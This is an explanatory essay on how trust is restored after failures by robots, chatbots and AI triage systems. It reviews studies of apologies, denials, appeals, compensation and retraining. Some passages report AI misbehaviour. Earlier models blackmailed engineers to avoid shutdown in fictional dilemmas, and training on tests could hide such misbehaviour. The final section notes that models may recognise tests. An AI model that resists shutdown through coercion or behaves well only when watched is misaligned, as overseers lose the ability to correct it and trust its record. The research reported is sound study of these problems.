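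Hennekens (2022), in *Trust and moral trade-offs in human-robot teams (HRTs)*, drew a different lesson from a closely related experiment. She found that trust was harder to restore when a partner's account showed a lack of benevolence than when it showed a lack of competence, and she recommended care in being open about utilitarian decisions. This may be sound advice about how to word an explanation. But if it means saying less, the hospital would be keeping the son's trust by hiding the rule he objects to, and he would have good reason to withdraw that trust if he found out.

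### When to give the reason

The robot in the firefighting game gave its reason when it refused to help, but this benefited trust only later in the game. Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional reaction to a refusal may be separate from the more considered judgement that follows. If so, a hospital that surveys relatives on the day they hear about the age rule will underestimate how much a justification can help trust.

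Waiting to give the reason could still be a mistake. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency if it had tried to repair trust after its failure instead of during it. The natural time for a triage system to give its reason is when it ranks the patients, or earlier. If patients know the rule on admission, they can object to it before anyone is denied a bed because of it.

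### Appeal and human review

Some people will reject the age rule however well the hospital defends it. They may still trust the triage system if they can appeal its decisions to someone with the power to change them, and they would have good reason to as long as the review is real.

The case for appeals relies more on argument than on experiments. Students in Kox and colleagues' missions could hear their partner but couldn't answer, players in the firefighting game could call the robot but couldn't contest its refusal, and Myers and Everett's participants could only rate their advisers. The closest evidence is Longoni and colleagues' finding that people expected fewer errors when an algorithm made only the first calculation for a human official. But that finding concerned mistakes in public benefits, where both sides would agree on the right answer once they had the facts. Zhang told PsyPost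 that human judgement and responsibility must sometimes "remain central", but her experiment didn't test human review.

An appeal can achieve the most when people already agree on the norm. If the system favours the director's brother, a reviewer can overturn the decision. If the son disputes the prediction that his mother will die, a doctor can look at her scan again and ask about things the system may not have taken into account, such as how active she was before she fell ill.

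A reviewer who can only check whether the system applied the age rule correctly will confirm that the woman is 70 and send her son away. To help him, the reviewer would need the power to make an exception or get the rule changed.

Exceptions also create problems. If the woman gets the bed after all, the younger man's family has a grievance, and they may have trusted the system because of the rule. Families who know how to argue with a hospital will also win more exceptions. The hospital could limit both problems by publishing in advance the grounds on which a reviewer may depart from the rule. People who accept those grounds would then see the exceptions as principled, but others would have one more thing to object to.

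Changing the rule takes too long to get the woman the intensive care bed, but a review that ends months later could decide what happens to the next 70-year-old. That may matter to the woman's son if he cares about the principle or expects to need the hospital himself, though it offers him little if he wanted someone to save his mother.

People also need an honest explanation to use an appeal, though explanations may do less than justifications to restore trust directly. If the hospital tells the son only that the system weighed many factors, he can't know whether to challenge a fact, the rule or favouritism.

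Human review can be superficial. A doctor with five minutes per case may approve whatever the system recommends. If reviewers overturn few decisions, that could mean that the system decides well or that they don't look closely. Supporters and critics of the age rule would also disagree about which decisions reviewers should overturn.

Researchers could test whether appeals help by asking people what they think of a rule before telling them about a decision under it. Everyone would then read a justification, and half would also learn that they could appeal. Researchers would learn the most by asking people who still reject the rule how willing they are to let the system handle their next case. A control group could read about an appeal that never succeeds. If this appeal raised trust just as much, the gain would have come from the offer of an appeal and would be little evidence of whether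 the system deserved the trust.

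## Apology and denial

An appeal takes staff and time, but a hospital or a machine can apologise for a failure, or deny it, in a sentence. Experiments with robots and chatbots have produced conflicting results about which reply helps restore trust, partly because researchers have used "apology" for quite different statements and "denial" for some that are closer to excuses.

### The parts of an apology

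A full apology can have six parts. If the triage system misread the woman's scan, the hospital could include all of them in a letter to her son:

| Part | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| Regret | "We are sorry that your mother didn't get a bed." |
| Cause | "Our system misread her lung scan." |
| Responsibility | "That was our fault." |
| Offer of repair | "We will pay for her care at another hospital." |
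| Promise | "From now on, a radiologist will check every scan." |
| Request for forgiveness | "We hope you can forgive us." |

Experiments rarely test all six parts of an apology together. The accused accountant said she was sorry, took responsibility and made a promise. A robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) said, "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again," which gives no cause and doesn't say whose mistake it was. Two experiments on apologies can produce different results because one left out the part that mattered. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, note that research on AI has paid less attention to requests for forgiveness and to admissions of moral wrong. The second gap matters most here, because critics of a contested decision usually want an admission of moral wrong.

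Ashktorab and colleagues also list the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind. Several go beyond the six parts. The person apologising names the moral principle that makes the act wrong, shares the victim's commitment to it, and no longer endorses the decision, even given the circumstances at the time. They also apologise for the actual wrong instead of a smaller one.

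The hospital could meet this standard after the misread scan, since everyone agrees that patients deserve an accurate reading. After the age rule, it could honestly do so only if it now believed the rule was wrong. "We are sorry that your mother lost her bed because of the rule" expresses regret but still endorses the decision. By Smith's standard, an apology only for not publishing the rule would substitute a smaller wrong for the one the son complains about. A hospital that still believes in its rule can honestly offer only a partial apology or a justification.

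### Denial, excuse and blaming others

People who deny a failure say that it didn't happen or that they didn't cause it. People who make an excuse admit that they caused it but say they couldn't reasonably have prevented it. Either group may blame someone else.

If the hospital tells the son that the system read his mother's scan correctly, that is a denial, which the scan could disprove. If it says that a power cut blurred the image, that is an excuse, which could be true even though the reading was wrong. If it says that the radiographer blurred the image, it is also blaming someone.

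Experimenters don't always keep denials and excuses apart. When the delivery robot "denied" a wrong delivery, it said it hadn't made a mistake and "the problem was with the room info" it had received. It didn't dispute that the delivery had gone to the wrong room, so this is closer to an excuse that blames whoever supplied the room number. The accountant's denial, which mentioned office politics, also mixed the two.

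### A robot that breaks its promise

Sebo and colleagues tested a plainer denial, in which a robot claimed not to have pressed a button it had just pressed. They had 82 people aged 18 to 32, recruited from Yale University and the surrounding town, each play a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Both sides scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally a player received a power-up, which could either blast every asteroid or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Blasting was usually the better move, earning participants about 90 points on average against 58 for freezing, so freezing Echo was mainly a way to annoy it.

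Before the third of ten rounds, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but it froze them during that round anyway. With 42 participants, it said "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which made the broken promise look like a competence failure. With the other 40, it said "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made it look like an integrity failure. After the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied pushing the button and said it didn't know how the freezing had happened.

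In the next round, every participant received a power-up and so had a chance to retaliate. After the game, they filled in a trust questionnaire and rated how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them, both on scales from 1 to 7. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the other averages that Sebo and colleagues report.

| Echo's reaction | Echo's reply | Participants who froze Echo in the next round | Trust in Echo | "Echo lied to me" |
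|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button!" | Apology | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| "I hit the wrong button!" | Denial | 29% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Apology | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Denial | 60% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

Of the 20 people who heard Echo cheer and then deny the act, 12 retaliated, compared with three of the 21 who heard it admit a mistake and apologise. Both the apparent motive and the reply had a statistically significant effect on retaliation. After the deliberate act, 12 people retaliated when Echo denied it and six when Echo apologised, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

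The accountant's case would suggest the opposite, since denial worked better than apology there when the charge was fraud. The most likely reason for the difference is that the students in that experiment had only hearsay to go on, whereas these participants had watched Echo freeze them, so a denial couldn't preserve much doubt. Echo had also contradicted itself by denying that it pushed any button moments after it had cheered or blamed the wrong button. Sebo and colleagues considered whether people were punishing this second lie and thought it unlikely, because those who heard a denial were no more likely overall to say that Echo had lied. But most participants in every group agreed that it had lied, probably because of the broken promise, so the question may not have been sensitive enough to detect another lie.

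On the questionnaire, by contrast, apology led to clearly higher trust than denial after the wrong button. After the deliberate act, trust was slightly higher with denial, though that difference could easily be due to chance. This is roughly the pattern Kim and colleagues found, and it means the group that retaliated most didn't trust Echo any less than the others.

Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, visceral reaction, while participants reflected more calmly when answering the questionnaire. The timing supports this explanation, since participants answered after seven more rounds, and in one they saw Echo pass up a chance to freeze them again. By their second power-up, in round six, people who had seen the deliberate act were no longer significantly more likely to freeze Echo than people who had seen the mistake.

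The ratings of lying suggest another, more speculative reason. The apology for the deliberate act amounted to a confession ("I promised I wouldn't, and I did"), and people who heard it were surer that Echo had lied (6.50) than people who heard the denial (5.05). A denial might leave people a little less certain of the robot's guilt, but they might also feel insulted at being expected to believe it. Their uncertainty would then affect their questionnaire answers, while the insult would lead them to retaliate.

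Freezing Echo was also an imperfect measure of distrust. Most participants said that strategy had influenced their choices, and retaliation correlated only weakly with trust (−0.29). Twenty participants felt they had promised Echo in return not to freeze it, and 90% of them never did, even though Echo had broken its own promise. Among the other participants, 52% never froze it. Sebo and colleagues suspect that the people who promised were more trusting to begin with.

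Echo always gave some reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether an apology or a denial was better than silence. Average trust was below the middle of the scale in all four groups, so the apologies may have limited the damage, but they didn't make people trust Echo.

### An AI teammate that keeps offending

In the experiment by Schelble and colleagues, which appeared online in 2022, forty teams of two people and one AI teammate each carried out three simulated missions. In every mission, the AI teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied it. The unethical teammate therefore offended repeatedly, unlike Echo, which broke one promise and then behaved well.

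Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it less, and neither an apology nor a denial effectively restored their trust. These teams scored no worse than the others and finished faster, so poor performance by the teammate is unlikely to explain the loss of trust.

The study does not establish that apologies are useless after an ethical violation. An apology that fails to restore trust may still slow its decline, but a reply followed every act, so the study could not measure how far trust would have fallen without one. The unethical teammate also did wrong again in the next mission, which gave people good reason to ignore its earlier apology. Forty teams, divided by the teammate's conduct and again by its reply, are too few to reveal a modest difference between apologising and denying.

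Neither apology nor denial helped in Textor and colleagues' focus groups either. Together with Echo's case, this suggests that an apology for a moral failure may calm people if the failure stops, but has little effect if it continues. A triage system that apologised for ranking one 70-year-old last and then ranked the next one last too would be in the same position as the unethical teammate.

### Which apologies chatbot users prefer

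The robots in these experiments recited fixed lines, while chatbots write apologies to suit the complaint. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between different apologies for three kinds of chatbot error. In one story, a user, Alice, says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot invents an academic article, and in the third, it gets a reservation time wrong because of a time zone.

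For each error, the researchers wrote a bare "I'm sorry", an explanatory apology that gave the cause, and an empathic apology that described the harm. In the bias story's explanatory apology, the chatbot attributed its assumption about women to stereotypes in its training data. In the empathic one, it acknowledged that biased recommendations can unfairly limit people's choices. After every apology, the chatbot gave Alice what she needed, such as a list of engineering careers.

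When the error was a wrong time, participants preferred the explanatory apology, followed by the empathic one. When the error was an invented article, no apology was significantly more popular than another. For bias, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one was no more popular than a bare "I'm sorry".

Explaining the cause of an error seems to help when people can use the explanation. Learning about the time zone tells them what to check next time, but they can do little with information about biased training data and may hear it as an excuse. Some participants did take it as a defence of the chatbot's sexism. Across all three stories, about 12% of those who turned down an explanatory apology complained that it made excuses or shifted blame. The apology needed to accept responsibility as well as explain the cause.

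The bias story also divided people, as the age rule would. In their comments, 40% treated the bias as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One participant found Alice "overly sensitive", while another saw "pretty blatant sexism in its programming". Some disliked the empathic apology because it made too much of the matter. This is some evidence that apologizing for a contested act can put off people who saw nothing wrong with it. However, the participants were judging a chatbot's choice of words and had nothing at stake.

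Choosing the better of two apologies is also different from trusting the chatbot again. Participants never saw an error without an apology, and Alice was satisfied every time. Participants said they would be more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it showed bias or invented an article. The apology they preferred for bias may just be the best available reply to a failure that apologies don't repair well.

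A 2026 experiment described by TU Dortmund, a German university, also measured use. After a simulated system failure, 261 people heard from conversational agents that either responded in a human-like way or explained what had gone wrong. Both approaches restored reported trust about equally, but more people kept using the agents that explained. Here too, questionnaire answers did not match behaviour, and a hospital that only surveyed its patients would have missed the advantage of explaining. The failure was technical, however, so the result applies more to the misread scan than to the age rule.

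### Whether an AI should blame itself

An apology that gives a cause can attribute it to the person or machine apologizing (an internal attribution) or to something else (an external attribution). Among people, taking all the blame repaired trust better after a competence failure. It is less clear that the same holds for machines.

*Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of 2026 research with the same title, describes two experiments in which people got advice from an AI or a human expert. Some participants estimated weights, which have a right answer, and others rated attractiveness, which is subjective. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error. It then said nothing, simply apologized, or apologized and blamed itself or an outside cause.

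The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice. The usual formula is:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 from the adviser and settles on 75, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. After an error and an apology, this weight fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert, so people forgave the AI less. A simple apology from the AI didn't significantly restore reliance or confidence. Giving a cause restored some reliance when people estimated weights, and blaming an outside cause worked better than self-blame. Outside blame also helped the AI more than the human expert. It made no significant difference to confidence in the advice, or to reliance on it when people scored attractiveness.

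The proposed explanation is that people think a machine's competence is fixed. They believe a human expert who takes the blame can learn from the mistake, but they see an AI's admission of fault as confirmation that it isn't good enough. This is plausible, but the two apologies were more alike than the labels "internal" and "external" suggest. In the internal apology, the AI attributed its error to features in the image that the tool didn't yet support. In the external apology, it attributed the error to a lack of similar images in the information people had given it. Both describe a system that can't handle an unfamiliar image. Since an AI learns from its data, it is odd to call gaps in that data an external cause. The preference for the external apology may have come from hearing about missing data rather than from hearing an AI blame something else.

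Other studies favour self-blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, AI agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites a finding that an apology in which the robot took the blame was a reliable choice across several types of robot failure.

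How human the machine seems may explain part of the conflict. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* describes an investment game in which 193 people took stock-market advice from an AI agent that was either human-like or machine-like. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, the human-like agent restored more trust when it blamed itself, while the machine-like agent restored more when it blamed its environment. OwnYourAI likewise recommends blaming outside causes only for systems that don't present themselves as human.

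By that reasoning, a chatbot that says "I" and chats like a friend should admit its errors. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) supports this. After a social chatbot gave people false information, corrections from the chatbot and from an outside source were equally effective at changing their beliefs, but only the chatbot's own correction left its credibility intact. Participants took it as a sign of honesty and saw the error as a good-faith mistake based on incomplete information. Some still trusted the chatbot less than before. Part of the benefit may have come from the chatbot disclosing the error itself, since people who hear about an error from someone else can wonder whether the chatbot would have mentioned it.

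Nearly all of these experiments concern mistakes. The evidence on ethical failures by machines is thin and mixed. Users disliked an apology that traced a sexist suggestion to training data, but the navigation robot that Webb and colleagues discuss did better when it blamed outside factors than when it admitted an integrity problem.

The distinction between internal and external causes is also harder to draw when several organisations share a system. If the triage software cites the hospital's age rule as the cause, that cause is external to the software but internal to the hospital. The hospital might in turn blame the supplier for recommending the rule. Both attributions could be accurate, and the son would still not know whether anyone would change the rule.

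### Whether a machine can apologise

In October 2024, a user told Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that the user's trust was important to it. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, use this exchange among others to argue that chatbots can't apologise. (All three also worked on the study of Alice's chatbot.) In outline, their argument is:

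1. An apology needs remorse, responsibility and a commitment to do better.
2. Chatbots have none of these.
3. So their apologies are empty.

They support the first premise with Smith's twelve features, but accept that Smith meant these as an ideal and that a genuine apology can lack some of them. They therefore add an argument that apologising is a kind of act. An umpire who calls a player out changes the state of the game, while a spectator who says the same words doesn't. Apologising similarly requires the right standing and attitudes as well as the right words.

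Remorse is the weakest part of this premise. A hospital director who took over last week could write to the son about the misread scan, accept the hospital's responsibility and order a radiologist to check every scan. Most people would still call the letter an apology, even though the director might feel no guilt about something that happened under someone else. If the letter neither accepted responsibility nor made a commitment, it would be worth little.

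On the second premise, Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots lack beliefs and intentions, though they acknowledge that other philosophers see something belief-like in the models. They argue that even if chatbots have some beliefs, these don't include the first-person beliefs that an apology needs. A chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because people wrote it in the texts it learned from, and a person can repeat someone else's "I am angry" without being angry. They also point out that many chatbots retain nothing from a conversation after the user closes it, so they can't keep a commitment made in it.

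That last point depends on the product, as they recognise, because some chatbots do carry information from one conversation to the next. But memory alone wouldn't let a chatbot commit itself, because its developers decide how the next version will behave and could undo whatever it had promised. It also can't accept responsibility by bearing a loss, as people do when they pay damages or lose a job.

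Their most persuasive evidence is that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. This evidence doesn't depend on any view about minds. If a person apologised that way, others would soon stop taking their apologies seriously.

If "empty" means that there is no remorse behind a chatbot's apology, the conclusion probably follows from what Magnus and colleagues say about chatbots' minds. But such an apology could still affect people. Participants who heard the robot Echo apologise rated it warmer than those who heard its denial (5.50 against 4.67 on a nine-point scale), and fewer of them retaliated. The conclusion is more doubtful if "empty" means that the words tell the user nothing, because that depends on when the chatbot apologises.

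Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a user thinks a complaint has a 50% chance of being justified. If a chatbot apologises after 95% of justified complaints and 90% of unjustified ones, its apology raises that chance only to 51%. If another chatbot apologises after 95% of justified complaints and 10% of unjustified ones, its apology raises the chance to 90%, so its apologies are useful even if it feels nothing.

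Magnus and colleagues anticipate this reply. They discuss the idea that users can treat a chatbot's statements as make-believe testimony. If a chatbot says a museum closes at five, users can pretend that someone has told them so, which gives them a claim about the world to act on or check. They argue that pretending the chatbot is sorry normally gives users only a story about the chatbot. But they concede that a better system could convey something real if it apologised more for graver errors and refused to apologise when it had been right.

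This reply is weaker than it seems. Alice learns as much from "I used the wrong time zone" as from "I'm sorry, I used the wrong time zone". The value lies in admitting the error and its cause, which a chatbot could do without expressing regret. Still, the word "sorry" can draw attention to an error that people would otherwise miss, which the sender may not want. *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps* (Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle, 2026) reports, from a large field study with a food delivery firm, that apologising to customers who hadn't noticed a problem can lower their trust and their repeat business. Those customers learned of the problem from the apology and responded to it.

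Another reply is that a chatbot can deliver an apology on behalf of the company that made it or uses it. The company can accept responsibility, pay compensation and commit to changes, so it doesn't matter that the chatbot can't. Magnus and colleagues give a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay" as an example of an apology that counts for little, but that is because the bank commits to nothing. If the recording told callers that the bank had charged them twice on Monday and had already refunded them, the apology would have some weight, even though a machine played it.

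A chatbot can pass on a company's apology only if someone at the company stands behind it, for example by approving each apology or by deciding in advance what the company will accept responsibility for and what it will do about it. If a chatbot makes up a heartfelt apology and nobody at the company learns of the complaint, it isn't passing on anyone's apology. The wording matters too, because "I'm so sorry" hides who is responsible, unlike "the hospital made a mistake." Many users already attribute responsibility to the humans behind a chatbot, as about 31% did when Ashktorab and colleagues asked people how far chatbots are responsible for what they do.

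A company that uses AI to write its apologies also takes a risk with people who want to know that somebody cared. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher examined apologies between colleagues because knowing that someone used an AI tool might make an emotional message seem less genuine. The woman's son might accept an automated letter about a billing error but resent one about his mother's bed. If the letter concerned the age rule, he would also want to know whether anyone at the hospital had decided the rule was wrong, and the triage system's letter could truthfully say so only if someone had.

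## Promises, compensation and changed behaviour

Substantive repair is repair by costly or checkable action, such as a hospital paying for the woman's care elsewhere or hiring a radiologist to check every scan. A hospital that doesn't intend to fix its triage system is less likely to take these steps, but it can still send her son a good letter of apology.

### Why a cost can make an apology believable

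Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that people can send at no loss to themselves and that nobody can verify. A bare apology is usually cheap talk, and it does little to distinguish sincere offenders from insincere ones because both offer it. A payment is better evidence of sincerity if insincere offenders are less willing to make it. Suppose the son thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital means to change. If 80% of hospitals that mean to change would pay for his mother's care, and only 20% of the others would, a payment should raise his estimate to 80%.

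Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, tested the effect of such gestures on 225 students. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got 3.6 points, and if neither did, each got 0.03. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 4. More points meant a better chance of winning $10.

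The other player was secretly a computer program. It cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds, stopped cooperating for several more, then apologised and proposed starting again. It offered some students nothing more. It offered others penance, which meant cooperating for one or two rounds while the student took the 4 points, and it asked the rest to state their terms. The table shows what students did in the last five rounds. They knew that the game was about to end, so they could only lose points by cooperating in the final round.

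| What came with the apology | Cooperative choices out of five | Cooperated in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2.16 | 24% |
| One round of penance | 3.50 | 36% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.32 | 47% |
| "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" (student named no terms) | 1.15 | 23% |
| The same question (student named terms) | 3.00 | 35% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 3.85 | 53% |

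Penance worked better than words alone, but two rounds worked no better than one, and neither one round nor two made up for what the students had lost. Students who set their own terms also asked for less than they had lost. The wording of the question seems to have mattered more than the amount of penance. When the program asked what it would take, 26 of 43 students named nothing, and Bottom and colleagues suspected that the question put the burden of repair on the victim. They reworded it and recruited 40 more students, and the new version got the most cooperation.

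The penance was too small a sacrifice to expose a cheat. By the time the program offered it, neither player was earning much, so giving the student a free round meant giving up only about 0.03 points. A cheat who planned to exploit the student again straight afterwards would have come out almost 4 points ahead. The students may have taken the offer as a sign of goodwill, or felt that they owed something in return. Both reactions restore cooperation, but neither gives much reason to think the offender has changed. Similarly, a small payment from a hospital that saves millions with its triage system should do little to convince the son that the hospital has changed.

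Even a large payment doesn't show why the offender made it. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (2011) describes four experiments on penance and on regulation, meaning rules or monitoring to prevent a repeat. Both could restore trust to the extent that they convinced people the offender had repented. But people found signs of repentance more informative after a competence failure than after a moral one, perhaps because someone with bad principles may pay only to escape the consequences. Payment may still be better than words alone after a moral failure. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, suggest that apology and reparation both matter after an act of prejudice, and that reparation matters especially for how well people receive the response.

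### Promises after a lie

A promise is easy to make, but the other person can later see whether it was kept. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would receive triple that amount, $18, and decide how much to give back. The researchers had decided in advance that the partner would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even in rounds when they kept their money.

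The partner also lied to half the participants, telling them before each of the first two rounds that it would return $12. Before the third round, it sent some people a promise to always return $9, some an apology, some both and some nothing. The table shows how much each message changed the share of people who passed the money, in percentage points, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

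| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Lies, no later promise or apology | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

A promise from a partner who hadn't lied restored trust sooner, but good behaviour alone had nearly the same effect by round six. If the partner had lied, the same promise raised the rate of passing the money in round three by only about 7 points. People who had heard the lies and received no later message were still much less likely to pass the money in round six, even after seeing the partner act fairly three times.

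Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception, but a seven-round game is too short to establish that. Their estimate of a 37-point long-run loss extends a fitted curve past the end of the game and has a standard error of 17 points, so the lasting loss could be much smaller or much larger. Some of the gap may also come from losing money rather than from being lied to, because the lies led more people to pass their $6 in round two, and so more of them lost it.

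The apology had no measurable effect, but it included no explanation or offer of repayment and didn't mention the lies. The researchers also ran the apology-only groups later than the others, which makes that comparison less reliable.

If the hospital had falsely told families that it never considered age, the son would object to the lie as well as the rule, and he would have good reason to doubt the hospital's next promise. A promise he could check would help more. If the hospital promises that "a radiologist will check every scan", he has little reason to believe it unless the hospital publishes how many scans a radiologist has checked.

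### Announcing an update

The makers of an AI system can promise to replace the part that failed, which people can't promise about themselves. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared an announcement of this kind with other replies. In the study, 300 people worked with a simulated AI that identified either shapes or animals. Some images were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, so people could see when the AI got them wrong. The others were obscure or invented.

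The AI got 80% of the first ten images right, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it apologised, denied fault, promised to improve, announced an update to its model or gave no reply. The table shows how much higher or lower final trust was, on a scale from 1 to 7, than when the AI gave no reply. The figures follow from the comparisons the researchers report.

| Reply | Shapes | Animals |
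|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Pareek and colleagues did not actually update the AI. People in the update group read a message, waited six seconds and then saw the same accuracy as everyone else. Their trust still ended higher than it had been after the first ten images, when the AI was equally accurate. The researchers also count apology as effective, but they report a significant advantage for it over denial, not over silence.

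The failure of the AI's promise seems to conflict with the large effect of a promise in the money game. This may be because people believe a human partner can choose to behave better but software cannot. A participant who distrusted the AI's promise wrote, "I assumed it was doing its best already." An update addresses that doubt by giving a reason to expect better answers. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the questionnaire came after ten more images, and in the money game most of the promise's effect had disappeared after three fair rounds.

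All of the AI's failures were mistakes, like the misread scan. People might respond differently to an update that removed the age rule, because some would want to keep the rule.

### Agents that compensate each other

AI agents increasingly deal with one another, and they can apologise or pay compensation. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied this in four language models. Their results concern cooperation between agents and don't show how people would respond.

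The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy could then apologise, saw what the other had done and made its next choice. In most games, apologising carried no penalty. In 480 games, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points. The table covers games in which one agent had just exploited a cooperative partner, and its last three columns count only those in which the exploiter then took over points.

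| Model | Paid compensation | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's results fit the idea that costly apologies are more convincing. When it apologised without paying, it went on to cooperate every time, but its partner did so in only 4 of 22 games. Claude's results point the other way: both agents cooperated in 9 of 16 games after an unpaid apology, but in 3 of 14 after a paid one. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that these results don't show what effect compensation has, because the agents chose when to pay.

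The mismatch between Claude's words and actions may reflect confusion rather than bad faith, since Claude sometimes recommended the uncooperative option while describing it as cooperation. The compensation was also nominal, because the experiment ended after the next choice and the transferred points never affected a later payoff. Compensation is evidence of someone's plans only if they mind giving it up. It is fair to assume that a student or a hospital does, but doubtful that a language model minds penalty points.

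### What retraining shows

Unlike an apology or payment, real retraining can remove a flaw. It also changes the system, so the old version's record, both good and bad, becomes weaker evidence about the new version.

Suppose the accountant who committed fraud is a piece of software. Its owner has 23% confidence in its honesty and, after years of accurate returns, 99% confidence in its skill. Suppose also that retraining has a 50% chance of making a dishonest system honest, never makes an honest one dishonest, and has a 10% chance of spoiling its skill. After retraining, the owner should have 62% confidence in its honesty and 89% in its skill. These figures are invented, and the 62% depends almost entirely on the assumed 50% chance. Nobody can learn the real chance from a developer's announcement that it has retrained the system.

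*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what it depends on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, on alignment training, which aims to make AI models behave as intended. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried two ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

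Training a model on thousands of dilemmas like those in a test, with an AI behaving well in each, cut its misbehaviour on that test from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

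The other method trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations resembled the test much less, but training on them produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a broader audit. The researchers think training carries over to new situations better when it teaches the reasons for good behaviour instead of only giving examples of it.

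Two retrained models can get nearly the same score on a test for different reasons. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which model has changed more generally. They would need to know how closely the training resembled the test, and how each model does on tests it wasn't trained for. A supplier could likewise retrain the triage system on cases comparing a 70-year-old with a 40-year-old until it stopped favouring the younger patient. The system might still give lower priority to patients with many prescriptions, which would disadvantage many of the same older patients.

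A method that worked on one model may also fail on another. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had learned from beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues tested the advice conversations on an older model and with a limited set of audits, so success there doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. People should therefore start with modest confidence in a retrained system and raise it if the system's later behaviour warrants it.

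### Good behaviour under observation

Later behaviour is weaker evidence if the system detects that someone is checking. In the example of the accountant, an employer needed ten honest returns after a fraud to regain 90% confidence in her honesty, assuming that dishonest accountants file honest returns 70% of the time. If they expect an inspection, they might do so 95% of the time. Each honest return then multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.04 (the 99% rate for honest accountants divided by 95%), and the employer needs 83 returns.

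| How often a dishonest accountant files an honest return | Honest returns needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 10 |
| 90% | 36 |
| 95% | 83 |
| 98% | 336 |
| 99%, the same as an honest one | No number is enough |

An employer can learn more about an accountant's honesty by checking returns she thinks nobody will read than by checking those she files under inspection. If a dishonest accountant would cheat on 30% of the unwatched returns, one honest return among them is about as much evidence of honesty as eight filed under inspection. Such checks are harder to run on language models, because a model may recognise a test that its developers meant to look like real work.

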